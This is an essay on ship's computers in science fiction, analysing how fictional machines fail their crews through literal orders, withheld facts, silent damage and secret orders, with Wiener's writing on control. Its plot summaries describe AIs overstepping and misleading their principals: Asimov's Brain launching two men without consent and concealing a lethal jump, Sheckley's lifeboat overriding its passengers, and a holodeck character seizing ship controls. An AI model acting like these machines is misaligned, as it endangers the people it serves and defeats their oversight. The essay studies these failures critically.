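# Ship's computers in science fiction and how they fail

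## What a ship's computer does in a story

In science fiction, a ship's computer runs a vessel or station that its crew depends on and cannot leave. It controls the doors and air supply, plots the route, monitors the engines, keeps the log and answers questions. The best-known example is HAL 9000 in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). *When We Go to Mars, Will We Have a Real-Life HAL 9000*, in Smithsonian Magazine, describes HAL as mission control, life support and crew member in one. Another example is the computer of the starship *Enterprise* in *Star Trek*.

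The combination of jobs matters more than any one of them. On a real mission, a controller on the ground can contradict the crew, and the crew can check an instrument by looking out of the window. When one machine navigates, monitors and reports, a mistake in one job tends to spread to the others, with no independent check to catch it. A ship's computer also differs from the robot, the genre's other stock thinking machine, because it controls the doors, so the crew can't lock it out of a room as they could a robot.

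### Why writers put the machine on a ship

Spaceships in fiction have been isolated from the start. The *Spaceships* entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces the early magazine spaceship back to vessels like Captain Nemo's submarine *Nautilus*, which gave their owners freedom and luxurious seclusion. Later writers made the seclusion harsher. Robert Heinlein's "Universe" (1941) did without faster-than-light travel and established the generation starship, whose voyage lasts longer than its passengers' lives. In Harry Martinson's poem *Aniara* (1956), a near-collision with an asteroid throws a ship bound for Mars off course and out of the solar system for good. If the computer on such an isolated ship is faulty, the crew can't bring in a technician or check its figures against another ship's.

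A crew depends on its ship's computer more than a clerk depends on an office one, because the crew may have only hours of air if it fails. In one old magazine story, which Project Gutenberg reprints, a captain is about to take off with a failing "computator", the device that protects a ship on its way through the asteroids. He admits that it may give out before he is halfway across, but he means to go anyway because his family is out there. He knows the state of his machine. In most of the stories relevant here, the crew doesn't, and can only find out by asking the computer itself.

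The setting's main advantage for a story is that the crew has to use the computer even to check the computer. A handful of people cannot include an expert on everything, and the people who built the computer are on Earth. A navigator who doubts the ship's position asks the computer, and if she doubts its answer, the test she runs also runs on the computer. She lacks an independent check, one that does not rely on the machine being tested, such as a star sighting by hand or a reading from another vessel. She also cannot easily switch the computer off, because it may control the air supply.

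The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that most spaceship fiction keeps a traditional naval rigour between people and their ships. Some writers of this fiction, including Heinlein, had served at sea. Navies run on orders, and they have long sent captains out with sealed ones. A ship's computer that takes orders therefore needs little explanation in these stories, and neither does one that has received orders the crew has not seen.

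### Four failures and four questions

Four failures recur in these stories:

- The order taken literally: a literal-minded machine carries out the words of an order where the speaker meant something else or something more.
- The fact not volunteered: the machine holds information that the crew needs and does not give it, because nobody has asked.
- The damage not reported: something breaks and produces no warning, a silent failure, so that the system looks healthy.
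- The secret order: someone has given the machine an instruction and hidden it from the crew it serves.

None of these requires a machine that hates anybody, or even one that has a mind. A badly designed pump controller could do the third. We therefore learn more about such stories by asking what the machine knew, what it said, who could check it and who could stop it than by asking the usual question of whether it is evil or mad.

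"Know" here means only that the machine had the information, from a sensor or an instruction. The first two questions belong together because the crew sees only the answer to the second. A computer with no sensor on a cracked pipe and a computer that has the reading but never passes it on look the same from the bridge, but the first needs a new sensor and the second needs new instructions. The check on the computer can be a person, an instrument or a second machine whose figures come from somewhere else. A twin running the same program on the same data is a weak check because it may well make the same mistake. A switch that stops the machine is not enough if the crew cannot survive the minutes after someone uses it.

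### Mechanical brains before 1939

The cultural historian H. Bruce Franklin begins his account in *Computers in Fiction* (2000) with *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), in which Jonathan Swift mocks an inventor whose hand-cranked engine produces books by shuffling all the words of a language. Franklin then turns to the chess-playing automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1770, a famous fraud with a man hidden inside. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that it could not be a pure machine, because a pure machine would always win and this one sometimes lost. Poe was right about the hidden man, but his reasoning was bad. Franklin takes this argument as a sign of how widely people believed that machines could not err, and a ship's crew that shares the belief has no reason to want an independent check on its computer.

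The nearest ancestor of the ship's computer in this early period is the global machine in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), which is set on Earth. People live in separate underground cells, where the machine supplies almost every bodily need, carries their conversations and treats their illnesses. They depend on it so completely that when it breaks down, their civilisation ends and only a few people on the surface survive. The plot would need little change if the cells were in orbit.

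In the pulps, the cheap American fiction magazines of the 1920s and 1930s, artificial brains by contrast often went mad and turned on their makers, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers*. Edmond Hamilton's *The Metal Giants* (1926), from the magazine *Weird Tales*, is typical. In it, an atom-powered metal brain builds an army of robots 300 feet tall and sends it against humanity. According to Dark Worlds Quarterly, a site devoted to old genre fiction, the brain's maker attacks the giants with an enormous wheel, the wheel's superstructure topples onto the brain, and every robot collapses at once. Miles J. Breuer's "Paradise and Iron" (1930) is another story of this kind.

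There were exceptions, such as John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), in which a kindly machine intelligence leaves humanity so that people will not stagnate in its care. Whether the machine rebels or leaves, the drama comes from its intentions rather than from whether a reading is correct.

### "Misfit": a calculator loses its bearings

The plot of Heinlein's "Misfit" depends on that. Campbell's magazine *Astounding* printed the story in November 1939, and the word "computer" does not appear in it, as Classics of Science Fiction notes in *“Misfit” by Robert A. Heinlein* (2022). But in an article on space warfare in the same issue, which The Past Presented discusses in *War in Space, 1939*, Malcolm Jameson said that gunnery between fast-moving ships would need a calculating machine.

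The story follows Andrew Jackson Libby, a shy and barely schooled boy in a labour corps whose job is to bore rocket tubes into an asteroid about a hundred miles thick. Captain Doyle plans to fire the tubes in the right order to push the asteroid into an orbit between Earth and Mars, where it will serve as a refuge for ships in distress. In the text reprinted in *The Classic Collection of Robert A. Heinlein*, the machine that fails is a "ballistic calculator", three tons of cams, gear trains and gyroscopes in the plotting room on the asteroid. Summaries often say instead that the ship's navigation computer fails. The transport ship has an "integral calculator", on which Doyle checks his navigator's corrections, but that ship has gone home months before the crisis. By then the asteroid is the vessel, and the men on it depend on the ballistic calculator for their course.

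On the last day of the approach, Libby sits at the machine and reads out its predictions for each salvo of rockets. One salvo is heavier than the rest and shakes the room. Observers report their tubes clear, but Libby falls silent, and Captain Doyle asks whether he has gone to sleep. Libby answers that the machine is no longer tracking, meaning its figures have stopped matching the asteroid's real motion. The chief fire controlman, who looks after the calculator, is already behind it, and after a couple of minutes he reports that the gyroscopes have tumbled. Recalibrating them will take at least twelve hours, and Doyle needs firing data in seven minutes.

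Libby then works out the settings for the next three tubes in his head and gives them to Doyle. Doyle asks if he is sure, Libby answers that "it has to be that", and Doyle orders his men to fire. Four hours later Libby is still reciting numbers. His face is grey, and he has fainted once.

The four questions have clear answers in this scene. The calculator held no information about its own fault, and Heinlein describes no bell or warning lamp, so this is a small early case of unreported damage. Libby raises the alarm. He can do the same sums himself and has spent the day admiring how well the machine kept up, which is presumably why he notices the error in what he is reading. Heinlein leaves open whether the fire controlman also noticed it or only moved fast when the boy spoke. The captain stops the machine simply by no longer using it, though he cannot stop the asteroid.

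For those seven minutes, Doyle has swapped one unverified calculator for another. He does have outside evidence of what Libby can do, because the navigator once questioned the boy on roots and logarithms with a reference book open. Outside confirmation of the orbit comes later, when observers at the asteroid's poles report steady readings and an admiral watching from his flagship signals his congratulations.

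In a related earlier episode, a veteran gunner, Larsen, works out an explosive charge, and Libby tells him that he has multiplied where he should have divided. Larsen later admits that he did the calculation twice and made the same mistake both times, because repeating his own work was not an independent check. Doyle wasn't relying on Larsen's arithmetic anyway. He has the pits cleared before every blast, however small, so that an error would waste work but not kill anyone.

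There is little evidence that "Misfit" founded a tradition. Readers of *Astounding* ranked it last in its issue, according to Classics of Science Fiction, whose reviewer found almost no interest in it in the letter column. Heinlein also uses the breakdown to give his hero a chance to act rather than to explore a problem with machines. Still, the characters trust an instrument that fails without warning, and somebody has to notice. That is much closer to the later ship stories than anything in *The Metal Giants*.

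### Giant machines, and minds aboard ship

ENIAC, the room-filling electronic computer that the United States Army unveiled in February 1946, changed what a fictional computer looked like. Until the 1940s, Franklin writes, authors had mostly pictured thinking machines in human shape. Afterwards they imagined huge installations that might do the computing for a whole society, such as EPICAC XIV in Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952). But A. E. van Vogt's Games Machine, an intelligent computer the size of a building, had already appeared in *Astounding* in the autumn of 1945, before most readers could have heard of ENIAC. And Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (March 1946) gave every household a small networked machine with a screen and keyboard.

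Hardly anyone else foresaw the small computer. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* gives the example of John Wyndham, who as late as 1959 had characters in the year 2044 feeding in programs on punched cards. Size may be one reason writers were slow to put thinking computers on spaceships, since a machine as big as a building would be hard to fit aboard. They did so occasionally, as when the Polish writer Stanisław Lem put one called Marax aboard the spaceship in *The Astronauts* (1951).

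The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction observes in its entry on artificial intelligence that early writers tended to assume a machine would become intelligent once engineers had solved the problems of building it. Van Vogt's Games Machine, for example, is basically a system for assessing job applicants, but it has a will of its own, which is taken for granted. A writer who needed a navigation computer for a ship could therefore give it a voice, opinions and a temper without explaining how it got them. The reader would then look for the cause of a failure in the computer's character instead of in its wiring or its orders.

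By the 1960s, thinking computers were common in science fiction and often in charge. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), an American defence computer becomes self-aware and finds more in common with its Soviet counterpart than with people. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a computer formed from merged war computers kills everyone on Earth except five people, whom it keeps to torture. The computer in Robert A. Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) is friendlier. It becomes conscious after repeated upgrades and joins a lunar revolution.

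Over the same years, writers began giving ships minds. Some put a human brain in the ship, as Thomas N. Scortia did in "Sea Change" (1956) and Anne McCaffrey in *The Ship Who Sang* (1969). Others let the ship's own computer develop a personality, like the one in Frank Herbert's *Destination: Void* (1966), which comes to think of itself as something like a god. Ibragimova's doctoral thesis, *Navigating the Posthuman* (2024), follows the sentient spaceship in fiction from 1941 to 2020. A machine of this kind does the work of Libby's calculator, but it can also talk, so it may be able to convince the crew that its figures are right when they are wrong.

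## Orders taken literally: "Escape!" and "The Lifeboat Mutiny"

The calculator in "Misfit" fails because its gyroscopes tumble. Six years later, in August 1945, the same magazine, *Astounding*, printed a story about a machine whose parts all work but which carries two men off into space because of the way somebody spoke to it. The publisher titled it "Paradoxical Escape", and Asimov (1950) reprinted it in *I, Robot* under his own title, "Escape!".

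In the book version, Consolidated Robots brings its competitor, U.S. Robots, about five tons of figures and equations on an interstellar engine. It offers a hundred thousand if the problem has no solution and U.S. Robots can say what is missing. For a working solution, it offers twice that, plus building costs and a quarter of the profits. The offer is odd because Consolidated has its own thinking machine, or had one until recently. The managers of U.S. Robots have heard that the same figures wrecked that machine, and they suspect Consolidated wants to wreck theirs too.

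Asimov's robots all obey built-in laws, the first of which forbids them to harm a human being. Alfred Lanning, the company's research director, says this law probably burned out Consolidated's machine. If the only solution to a problem would kill people, a machine has to treat the problem as insoluble. But if its owners have also demanded an answer urgently, it can neither answer nor refuse, and the conflict burns it out. The characters later discover that Lanning is right. The engine works by a jump through space during which the passengers are dead, though they come back to life on the other side. Consolidated's machine broke down when it reached the deaths in its calculations.

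U.S. Robots has a machine called the Brain, a two-foot globe in a guarded vault, with the personality of a child. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, thinks this will protect it, because a child takes things less seriously. She plans to feed it the figures a little at a time, so that it will hesitate at the dangerous part and reject it before any damage occurs. The company could then tell Consolidated that there is no solution, collect the hundred thousand and develop an engine at its leisure.

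Before the first sheet goes in, Calvin warns the Brain that the solution might involve harm to people. She tells it not to get excited, because "in this case, we don't mind -- not even about death". When it reaches the sheet that involves harm, it should stop and return that sheet. Hours later the Brain has taken in the equivalent of some seventeen fat volumes of mathematical physics without returning any sheets. It offers to build a ship in about two months if it gets some robots to do the work. When Calvin asks whether there was any difficulty, it replies only that the problem "took long to figure".

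At the end of the story Calvin works out what went wrong and blames herself. She had told the Brain to hand back the sheet, but she had also told it, only to keep it calm, that nobody minded about death. That reassurance lowered the importance of human death in the Brain's reasoning just enough for it to look again at the equation that had ruined the other machine. The Brain then saw that the deaths were temporary, so it accepted the sheet.

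### A ship without controls

When the robots stop work, two field testers, Gregory Powell and Michael Donovan, go aboard to inspect the ship. They find bare silvery walls, a corridor of identical rooms and, in the nose, a window, two chairs and a single dial. The dial measures distance in parsecs, each a little over three light years, up to a million. They can't find a pilot room, controls or engines, so Powell concludes that the ship can't fly. Then the airlock refuses to open. By the time they get back to the window, the ship has left Earth and the sky is black and full of stars.

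They can't steer the ship, stop it or find out where it is going. A voice from Earth asks for their position and they shout back, but the ship can only receive messages. A wall panel opens to provide food, but only beans and milk. The ship makes its jump some days later. Both men feel themselves die, and while he is dead Powell hears an advertisement for coffins. When they recover, the needle points to 300,000 parsecs and they are outside the galaxy.

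Powell's only reason for hope is that the First Law prevents the Brain from hurting them. Donovan answers that Consolidated's machine had the same data and broke down because, according to the experts, interstellar travel killed people. He asks which robot Powell is going to trust, and nothing on the ship can help them answer.

The people on Earth know little more. Calvin won't ask the Brain directly whether the men will die, because the question might destroy it while it is flying the ship. It tells her that the men have plenty of food and that the trip ought to be interesting for them, which is true but leaves out the jump. Many hours later she accidentally asks whether the jump will hurt them. The Brain goes quiet, then asks whether it has to answer.

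Peter Bogert, the company's mathematician, comes closest to checking the Brain's work independently. He goes back to its figures for the engine and within two hours works out that life cannot exist during the jump, but the ship has already left. His check is also incomplete, because he finds that those aboard will die but misses that they will come back to life.

By coaxing, Calvin learns that the Brain has been playing a practical joke. Accepting the deaths, even as temporary ones, unbalanced it slightly, and it took refuge in humour. The missing controls, the one-way radio and the beans were part of the joke. The Brain brings both men home unharmed, but nobody at U.S. Robots could have made it do so, and shutting it down would have left the ship without a pilot.

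### The wrong passengers

In Robert Sheckley's "The Lifeboat Mutiny", published in *Galaxy* in April 1955, the trouble comes from a computer that misidentifies its passengers, not from a badly worded order. According to Black Gate's review of the issue, *Galaxy Science Fiction, April 1955*, Gregor and Arnold run the AAA Ace Interplanetary Decontamination Service and are hired to make a water-covered planet called Trident more habitable. They buy a used lifeboat to get around in. The boat runs itself, and its makers designed it to serve a species called the Dromes and keep them alive no matter what. When the two men tell it that they are human, it concludes that they are Dromes suffering from delusions.

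The boat assumes that its passengers are Dromes, because it carries Dromes, and its reasoning from there is hard to fault. A Drome who says he is human must be ill, and a lifeboat should not let a sick passenger talk it into something that would kill him. The boat therefore has to refuse any order that makes sense only if the men are human, such as an order to provide the conditions humans need. Each protest gives it more evidence of the delusion. Its designers might even have wanted this, since people in lifeboats are sometimes feverish or in shock, and a boat should not open the hatch for anyone who asks.

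Unlike the passengers in "Escape!", Gregor and Arnold know what the machine believes and that it is wrong. They can't correct it, because the boat has learned to discount what they say. Tangent Online's *X Minus One*, a note on the radio version broadcast in September 1956, calls the story a tale of wits in which the men, aboard an abandoned boat built for war, are doomed unless they size up their situation and outthink the computer. Since telling the truth has failed, they have to use the boat's own rules and find something it would do for a Drome that would also save a man.

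### Three faults under one name

People would call both machines literal-minded, but the word covers at least three different faults, and each needs a different repair.

Calvin's speech in the vault is a badly worded order. She has a good reason for saying something she doesn't mean, but her listener takes it seriously. Better wording would have prevented the trouble, and a colleague who read the speech beforehand might have caught the mistake.

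The lifeboat mistakes its passengers for Dromes. Better wording can't fix that, since the boat would treat even the most carefully drafted order from Gregor as a symptom of a Drome's confusion. The boat sets aside what its passengers say in favour of what it takes to be their real interest, so it isn't literal in the ordinary sense. We would want it to do this if they really were confused Dromes. It needs a way to tell a human from a Drome that doesn't depend on what the passenger says, such as a medical test or a setting that the seller could have changed.

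The launch of the Brain's ship illustrates a missing background assumption. When Calvin asks what has happened, the Brain says that the two men who were supposed to test the ship were inside and everything was ready, "So I sent it off." Nobody in the story tells it to wait until the men agree to leave, and people arranging a test flight would hardly think to say so. The Brain was already in a joking mood and may have enjoyed surprising the men, so the accident on the Moon in James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) is a cleaner example.

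This fault is the hardest to repair. People can check an order for bad wording and test a premise, but they can't write down every assumption that an order leaves unstated.

### Wiener and the monkey's paw

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, generalized this difficulty. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that people don't necessarily keep control of a machine just because they made it. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice. People might eventually understand everything such a machine does, he argued, but perhaps only long after it has done it.

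Wiener's main example of literalness is the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice. A boy enchants a broom to fetch water, cannot remember the spell that stops it and nearly drowns before his master returns. His industrial version is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a learning machine trained on war games to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. If the rules of the game did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. He concluded that people who cannot interfere once a machine has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

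Four years later, Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.* and discussed "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs, at greater length. A couple get a dried paw that grants three wishes, and the husband wishes for £200. Soon afterwards a man from the factory where their son works comes to say that the son has died in an accident and that the company is offering them £200. They wish him back, hear knocking in the night and use the last wish to send him away. Wiener wrote that magic of this kind grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and that we may expect automatic machines to do the same.

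In the story of the paw, unlike "Escape!" and "The Lifeboat Mutiny", the wish is clear, and the couple get exactly the sum they named, as an ordinary compensation payment. Their mistake is that they never thought to say their son must not die for it. They make no slip like Calvin's, and the paw does not mistake them for anybody else. The apprentice can see the water rising, and his master comes home in time, but the couple see nothing wrong until the man from the factory is at the door, when their son is already dead. Asimov's ending is lucky because the overlooked deaths turn out to be reversible.

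Wiener drew a practical point about oversight from this. People usually get what they want in stages, checking as they go and turning back if something looks wrong, but they can't do this with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached its goal. He said that he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could grab when he saw a tree coming. Powell and Donovan can see out of their ship but can't steer it. The opposite problem is having an off switch but not knowing when to press it. In the 1960 article Wiener illustrated this with locomotor ataxia, a disease in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

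Wiener was also wary of "failsafe" devices, which are designed to break down harmlessly, like a pump that empties itself instead of exploding. He argued that they help against a danger somebody has foreseen but do little against one nobody has recognised. The lifeboat, which protects its passenger whenever it is in doubt, is such a device, and its designers apparently hadn't foreseen a passenger who wasn't a Drome.

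The folk tales are weaker evidence than he suggested. He lists the genie in the *Arabian Nights* among his literal-minded agents, but the genie has sworn to kill whoever frees him out of spite, whatever the wording of the request. The holy man who enchanted the paw also had a motive, which was to prove that defying fate is folly. A machine built without such a motive would not select the cruellest way to find £200. It would take whatever route was available, which might well be harmless. The bottle factory is a better example because it involves no malice.

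### Would a machine that can talk be so literal?

An obvious objection to these stories is that it seems odd for a machine that can follow a joke or a hint to miss the point of an order. A simple calculator may be literal because it has no idea what its owner wants, but a machine that can hold a conversation has to work out what people mean all the time, since they leave so much unsaid.

Asimov's "Escape!" supports the objection up to a point. Calvin tells the managers that the Brain "doesn't really understand what it does". Yet when she visits, it guesses that she has come with a question, because she usually carries a book when she wants to ask one. Its practical joke also depends on knowing what the two men would expect from a ship, since leaving out the controls could hardly have been funny, even to the Brain, unless it knew that pilots want them. So Calvin is wrong, or at least her remark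 is too simple, because the Brain knows what people want and for a while does something else.

The objection also fails because understanding an intention is different from acting on it. Employees who work to rule know what their manager wants but still follow the written instructions literally. Wiener wrote that a goal-seeking machine "will not necessarily seek our goals unless we design it for that purpose". Better understanding does not by itself change the goal, which is why specification gaming remains a problem in AI systems that can talk. But a machine that can talk can also ask what people mean. The Brain could have asked Calvin whether she really didn't mind about death, and that one question would have been enough, though she might have been afraid to answer it.

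A computer that understands a speaker's intention can therefore still plausibly take orders literally, but the author needs to give a reason. Asimov's reason is that the computer's mind is slightly off balance. Sheckley's lifeboat acts on what it thinks its passengers need, but it is wrong about who they are. Telling it to look past their words to their intention would make matters worse, since it already does that. Wiener compared this kind of conflict to slavery, where an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, although complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. The lifeboat presents the same problem, because if it is intelligent enough to overrule a delirious passenger, it can also overrule a sane one.

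## Computers that answer only what they are asked: the Enterprise and Icarus II

The computer of the starship *Enterprise*, in the television series *Star Trek*, answers only the question a crew member asks, then waits. Unlike Sheckley's lifeboat, it almost never argues with the people aboard about what is good for them. It can find anyone on the ship, search a vast library and read the state of the engines, but it seldom mentions that something is wrong, so the crew usually have to suspect trouble before they can learn about it.

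In the original series (1966–69), the computer has a flat, mechanical voice and no name. Scalar's *Star Trek (1966-69)* describes it as a mainframe, a single machine that many people share, which does only what people have programmed it to do. When a computer in the series does harm, as the experimental M-5 does, the people who made it are to blame.

*Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–94) put a more capable computer on a new *Enterprise*, and designers of voice assistants later took it as a model. According to the guide for the show's writers, quoted in BW Spotlight, the computer can present any information "almost instantly upon request", and characters can have intelligent conversations with it as if it were sentient. In the episodes it is usually terser and can be rather obtuse. The writer Andrew Dana Hudson points out in Sci-fi Interfaces' *Make It So* that it may respond to a request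 for a glass of water by asking for a temperature.

The Enterprise's computer sometimes gives alerts when no one has asked it a question, as shown in the fan transcripts collected by Lundquist (2016) in *tng json*. In the first episode, "Encounter at Farpoint", a collision alert sounds before anyone has asked what lies ahead. In "Symbiosis" (1988), the computer announces a Yellow Alert to all decks, though only because Captain Picard has just ordered one. An alarm for an obstacle in front of the ship is easy to build because the obstacle is dangerous whatever the crew think, but an alarm for a fact that matters only because the crew believe something false is much harder to build.

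### A false record in "Court Martial"

In "Court Martial", first broadcast on 2 February 1967, Captain Kirk nearly loses his career because of a computer recording. After an ion storm, the *Enterprise* stops at a starbase for repairs. Its records officer, Benjamin Finney, is missing, and was apparently still inside a pod that Kirk jettisoned. Kirk remembers waiting until the ship was on red alert, the highest state of emergency. But the court watches the computer's visual log, which shows him pressing the button during a yellow alert, when nothing yet forced him to, and he has only his memory to set against it.

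Reactor's *Court Martial* recounts that Spock, the first officer, does a routine survey of the computer and finds no fault. Such a survey presumably needs the computer's own help, so it can hardly expose someone who controls the programs. During a recess, Kirk remarks that Spock may be able to beat his next captain at chess, which gives Spock the idea of playing three-dimensional chess against the computer.

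Spock programmed the computer with everything he knew about chess, so he should do no better than draw against it, but he wins several games in a row. The audience sees him win his fourth game and go straight to the court, where he claims five wins. A listener to Mission Log's *Court Martial* episode complained that he had no time to play the fifth.

The chess games are an independent check because Spock can judge the result without the computer's help. He knows the rules, he can see the board, and he knows how well the computer should play because he programmed it. Checking the log against the ship's alert records would only compare one file in the computer with another, and whoever forged the first could have forged the second. To defeat Spock's test, the forger would have had to anticipate that someone would check the log by playing chess against the computer.

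Spock's chess wins suggest that somebody has tampered with the programming, but they don't show who did it or whether the same person changed the log. Spock was also lucky, because a more careful forger would have left the chess program alone. The games would have ended in draws, and the log would have looked more trustworthy than before.

Kirk's lawyer, Samuel Cogley, demands that the court move to the *Enterprise* so that his client can face the main witness against him, the computer. According to *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* (2015), Spock testifies there that only three people aboard could have altered the programming and the visual records: Kirk, Finney and Spock himself. Kirk then explains that he ordered a search for Finney after the pod was jettisoned, in case he was injured. Cogley points out that such a search assumes the missing man wants to be found.

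The officers find Finney by his heartbeat. The ship's sensors pick up every heartbeat aboard, and the officers mask the ones they can account for. Dr McCoy does this on the bridge with a hand-held device, which according to PowerPop (2023) was really a microphone without its cable. The remaining heartbeat belongs to Finney, who is hiding in the engineering section. This check is less independent than the chess because the officers hear the heartbeats through the ship's own equipment, but they rule out the known ones themselves. The same sensors could presumably have picked up Finney's heartbeat at any time since the storm, if anyone had thought to ask for it.

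### Finding the right question in "Remember Me"

In "Remember Me", first broadcast on 22 October 1990, the computer answers Dr Beverly Crusher's questions truthfully, but about the wrong universe. An accident in her son Wesley's experiment with the engines has trapped her in a small bubble of space shaped by her thoughts. The bubble contains an *Enterprise*, which she takes for the real one.

People on this ship keep disappearing, and only Crusher remembers them. According to Memory Alpha's *Remember Me (episode)*, the real ship carries 1,014 people, but after Crusher's elderly friend and all her medical staff have gone, the android officer Data tells her the crew numbers 230, and later it is 114. Finally she is alone on the bridge with Captain Picard, who sees nothing odd about two people running a ship that size. She asks the computer to read out his life signs continuously. As she starts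 to speak to him, the readout stops and his chair is empty. No alarm sounds, because she had asked only for life signs and there are no more to read.

Crusher then questions the computer as though she were diagnosing a patient. When asked, it says the ship's primary mission is to explore the galaxy, and it agrees that she lacks the skills to do this alone. She asks why she is the only crew member, and it replies that the information is not available. She orders a course for the home planet of the Traveler, an alien who might understand what is going on, but the computer tells her that no such planet exists. The viewscreen shows a field of energy and no stars. By now she suspects that the fault lies in the universe and not in her, so she asks the computer about the nature of the universe, and it answers that it is "a spheroid region, 705 meters in diameter".

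That answer leads her to ask for a picture of the universe. She recognises the shape from a diagram of Wesley's experiment and realises that she is the one who has disappeared. After asking more about warp bubbles, she concludes that the vortex that has twice nearly pulled her in may be a way home. She guesses that Wesley will open it in engineering, and she jumps through as the bubble collapses.

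For much of this time, the computer has no useful information to volunteer. The bubble's records don't contain the missing people, so "not available" may be the correct reply. It could have mentioned the size of the universe much earlier, but a computer that belongs to a universe a few hundred metres wide has no reason to flag the figure as abnormal. Only Crusher remembers that there used to be stars. Her memory, like Kirk's in the courtroom, contradicts every record on the ship, and at one point she agrees to see the ship's counsellor in case she is mentally ill. TrekToday's reviewer praises her for asking all the right questions once she is alone with the computer. Back on the real ship, she asks Picard, rather than the computer, how many people are aboard.

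### A loose request in "Elementary, Dear Data"

Most of Crusher's questions are too narrow, but in "Elementary, Dear Data", first broadcast on 5 December 1988, the engineer Geordi La Forge makes a request that is too broad. He and Data are playing Dr Watson and Sherlock Holmes on the holodeck, a room that simulates places and people. Data has read all the Holmes stories and solves the first mystery instantly, which spoils the game. Dr Katherine Pulaski doubts that he could solve one he hadn't read. The computer's next attempt only joins two parts of another Holmes story, and Data solves that as well (Great Books Guy, 2024). La Forge then asks the computer for an opponent "capable of defeating Data".

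La Forge means somebody who can beat Data at playing Holmes, but his order literally calls for somebody who can beat Data himself. An ordinary simulated villain could not do that, so the computer makes Professor Moriarty, Holmes's enemy in the stories, conscious. Green (2007), in *Elementary, Dear Data*, attributes the loss of the holodeck's safety controls to the same wording. Moriarty has seen La Forge call up the arch that holds the controls, and he learns to do the same. He kidnaps Pulaski, hands Data a drawing of the *Enterprise* and begins to take over the ship. Picard settles the matter by talking to Moriarty, accepting that he has a right to life and promising to look for a way for him to exist outside the holodeck.

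Tessier (2014) blames La Forge for misspeaking but also partly blames whoever programmed the computer. That seems fair. The computer asks La Forge to define the program's parameters, and he tells it to do whatever is necessary, but the question sounds like a routine prompt and gives him no idea what he is agreeing to. He would surely have stopped if the computer had told him that the order required a new mind with access to the ship's controls. Susan Calvin's speech to the Brain in "Escape!" went wrong in much the same way, and she got no prompt.

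The one outside sign of what the computer had done was a surge of power that Lieutenant Worf noticed on the bridge as La Forge gave the order. According to Fandom, the surge passed quickly and nobody investigated.

### The fifth person on Icarus II

Danny Boyle's film *Sunshine* (2007) has the clearest case of a computer that holds a fact its crew badly needs. The ship *Icarus II* is carrying a bomb to reignite the dying Sun, and its computer, Icarus, talks to the crew. The navigator, Trey, left the ship's shields misaligned. During the repairs, as the SF Encyclopedia recounts, reflected sunlight started a fire in the garden that makes the crew's oxygen, leaving them short of air. They then searched the lost first ship, *Icarus I*, for help and returned with fewer people.

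Five of the crew remain: Trey, the physicist Capa, the engineer Mace, the pilot Cassie and the biologist Corazon. Corazon calculates that they have only enough oxygen for four people to reach the Sun. The group reluctantly decides that Mace should kill Trey, but Trey has already killed himself.

Icarus then tells Capa that the crew won't live long enough to deliver the bomb. He objects that they have enough oxygen for four, and Icarus agrees that four could survive on it. Capa says there are only four of them and, when Icarus contradicts him, names Mace, Cassie, Corazon and himself. In the lines that TV Tropes transcribes, Icarus answers that there are five crew members. Capa asks who the fifth is, and Icarus doesn't know. He asks where the fifth is, and Icarus says the person is in the observation room.

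The fifth person is Pinbacker, the insane captain of *Icarus I*, who boarded *Icarus II* while its crew were searching his ship. A viewer on Movie Mistakes objects that Icarus should have sensed Pinbacker immediately, since it registers Capa and Mace as soon as they reach the airlock. It may well have done so, because by the time Capa asks, it has Pinbacker's position and has included him in its oxygen forecast, though it doesn't have his name.

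All The Tropes' *Sunshine (film)* treats Icarus as a computer that works exactly as its designers intended. It can give warnings, and when Mace works on the mainframe, it tells him that a panel can't stay out of the coolant for long. But apparently nobody designed it to report a stranger. It even calls Pinbacker a crew member, as if anyone breathing aboard must belong to the crew. The makers of Sheckley's lifeboat also assumed too much, expecting every passenger to be a Drome, but the designers of *Icarus II* had a better excuse, since they could hardly have expected anyone to board a ship so close to the Sun.

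Pinbacker was already aboard when the group decided that Trey had to die. If they had asked Icarus how many people were on the ship, they would have learned that a stranger was using their air and that killing Trey would still leave one person too many. They probably didn't ask because, after months together on a sealed ship, they thought they already knew.

### Why writers keep the computer quiet

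The silence helps build suspense. Capa's exchange with Icarus lets the audience do the sum along with him, and an announcement at the airlock would have spoiled one of the film's best scares. The silence also helps with exposition. In "Remember Me", Crusher is alone for about 40 per cent of the episode, by director Cliff Bole's estimate, and her questions to the computer let her reason aloud. This explanation fits all these stories, but it doesn't account for why audiences accept a computer that behaves so oddly.

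The Enterprise's computer answers only what it is asked, which may have seemed acceptable in the 1960s because people who used a mainframe typically handed in a job and waited for the result. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Course optimal, the Stoic Guru, and the Active Academy* calls such a fictional computer a Stoic Guru, which holds great truths but gives them only in answer to a direct question. In its example, from *Starship Troopers* (1997), a young pilot, Ibanez, has plotted a more efficient course, and her colleague Barcalow asks the computer to check it. The screen flashes "COURSE OPTIMAL". The article argues that a computer able to recognise the best course should have found and offered it before she did.

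The article's alternative is the Active Academy, a group of professors who never stop working on a problem. They give an educated guess with caveats, then report back when they find a better answer or when new information changes the old one. The article grants that computing time may still have seemed scarce in 1997, but argues that a ship should use what it has for safe navigation before almost anything else.

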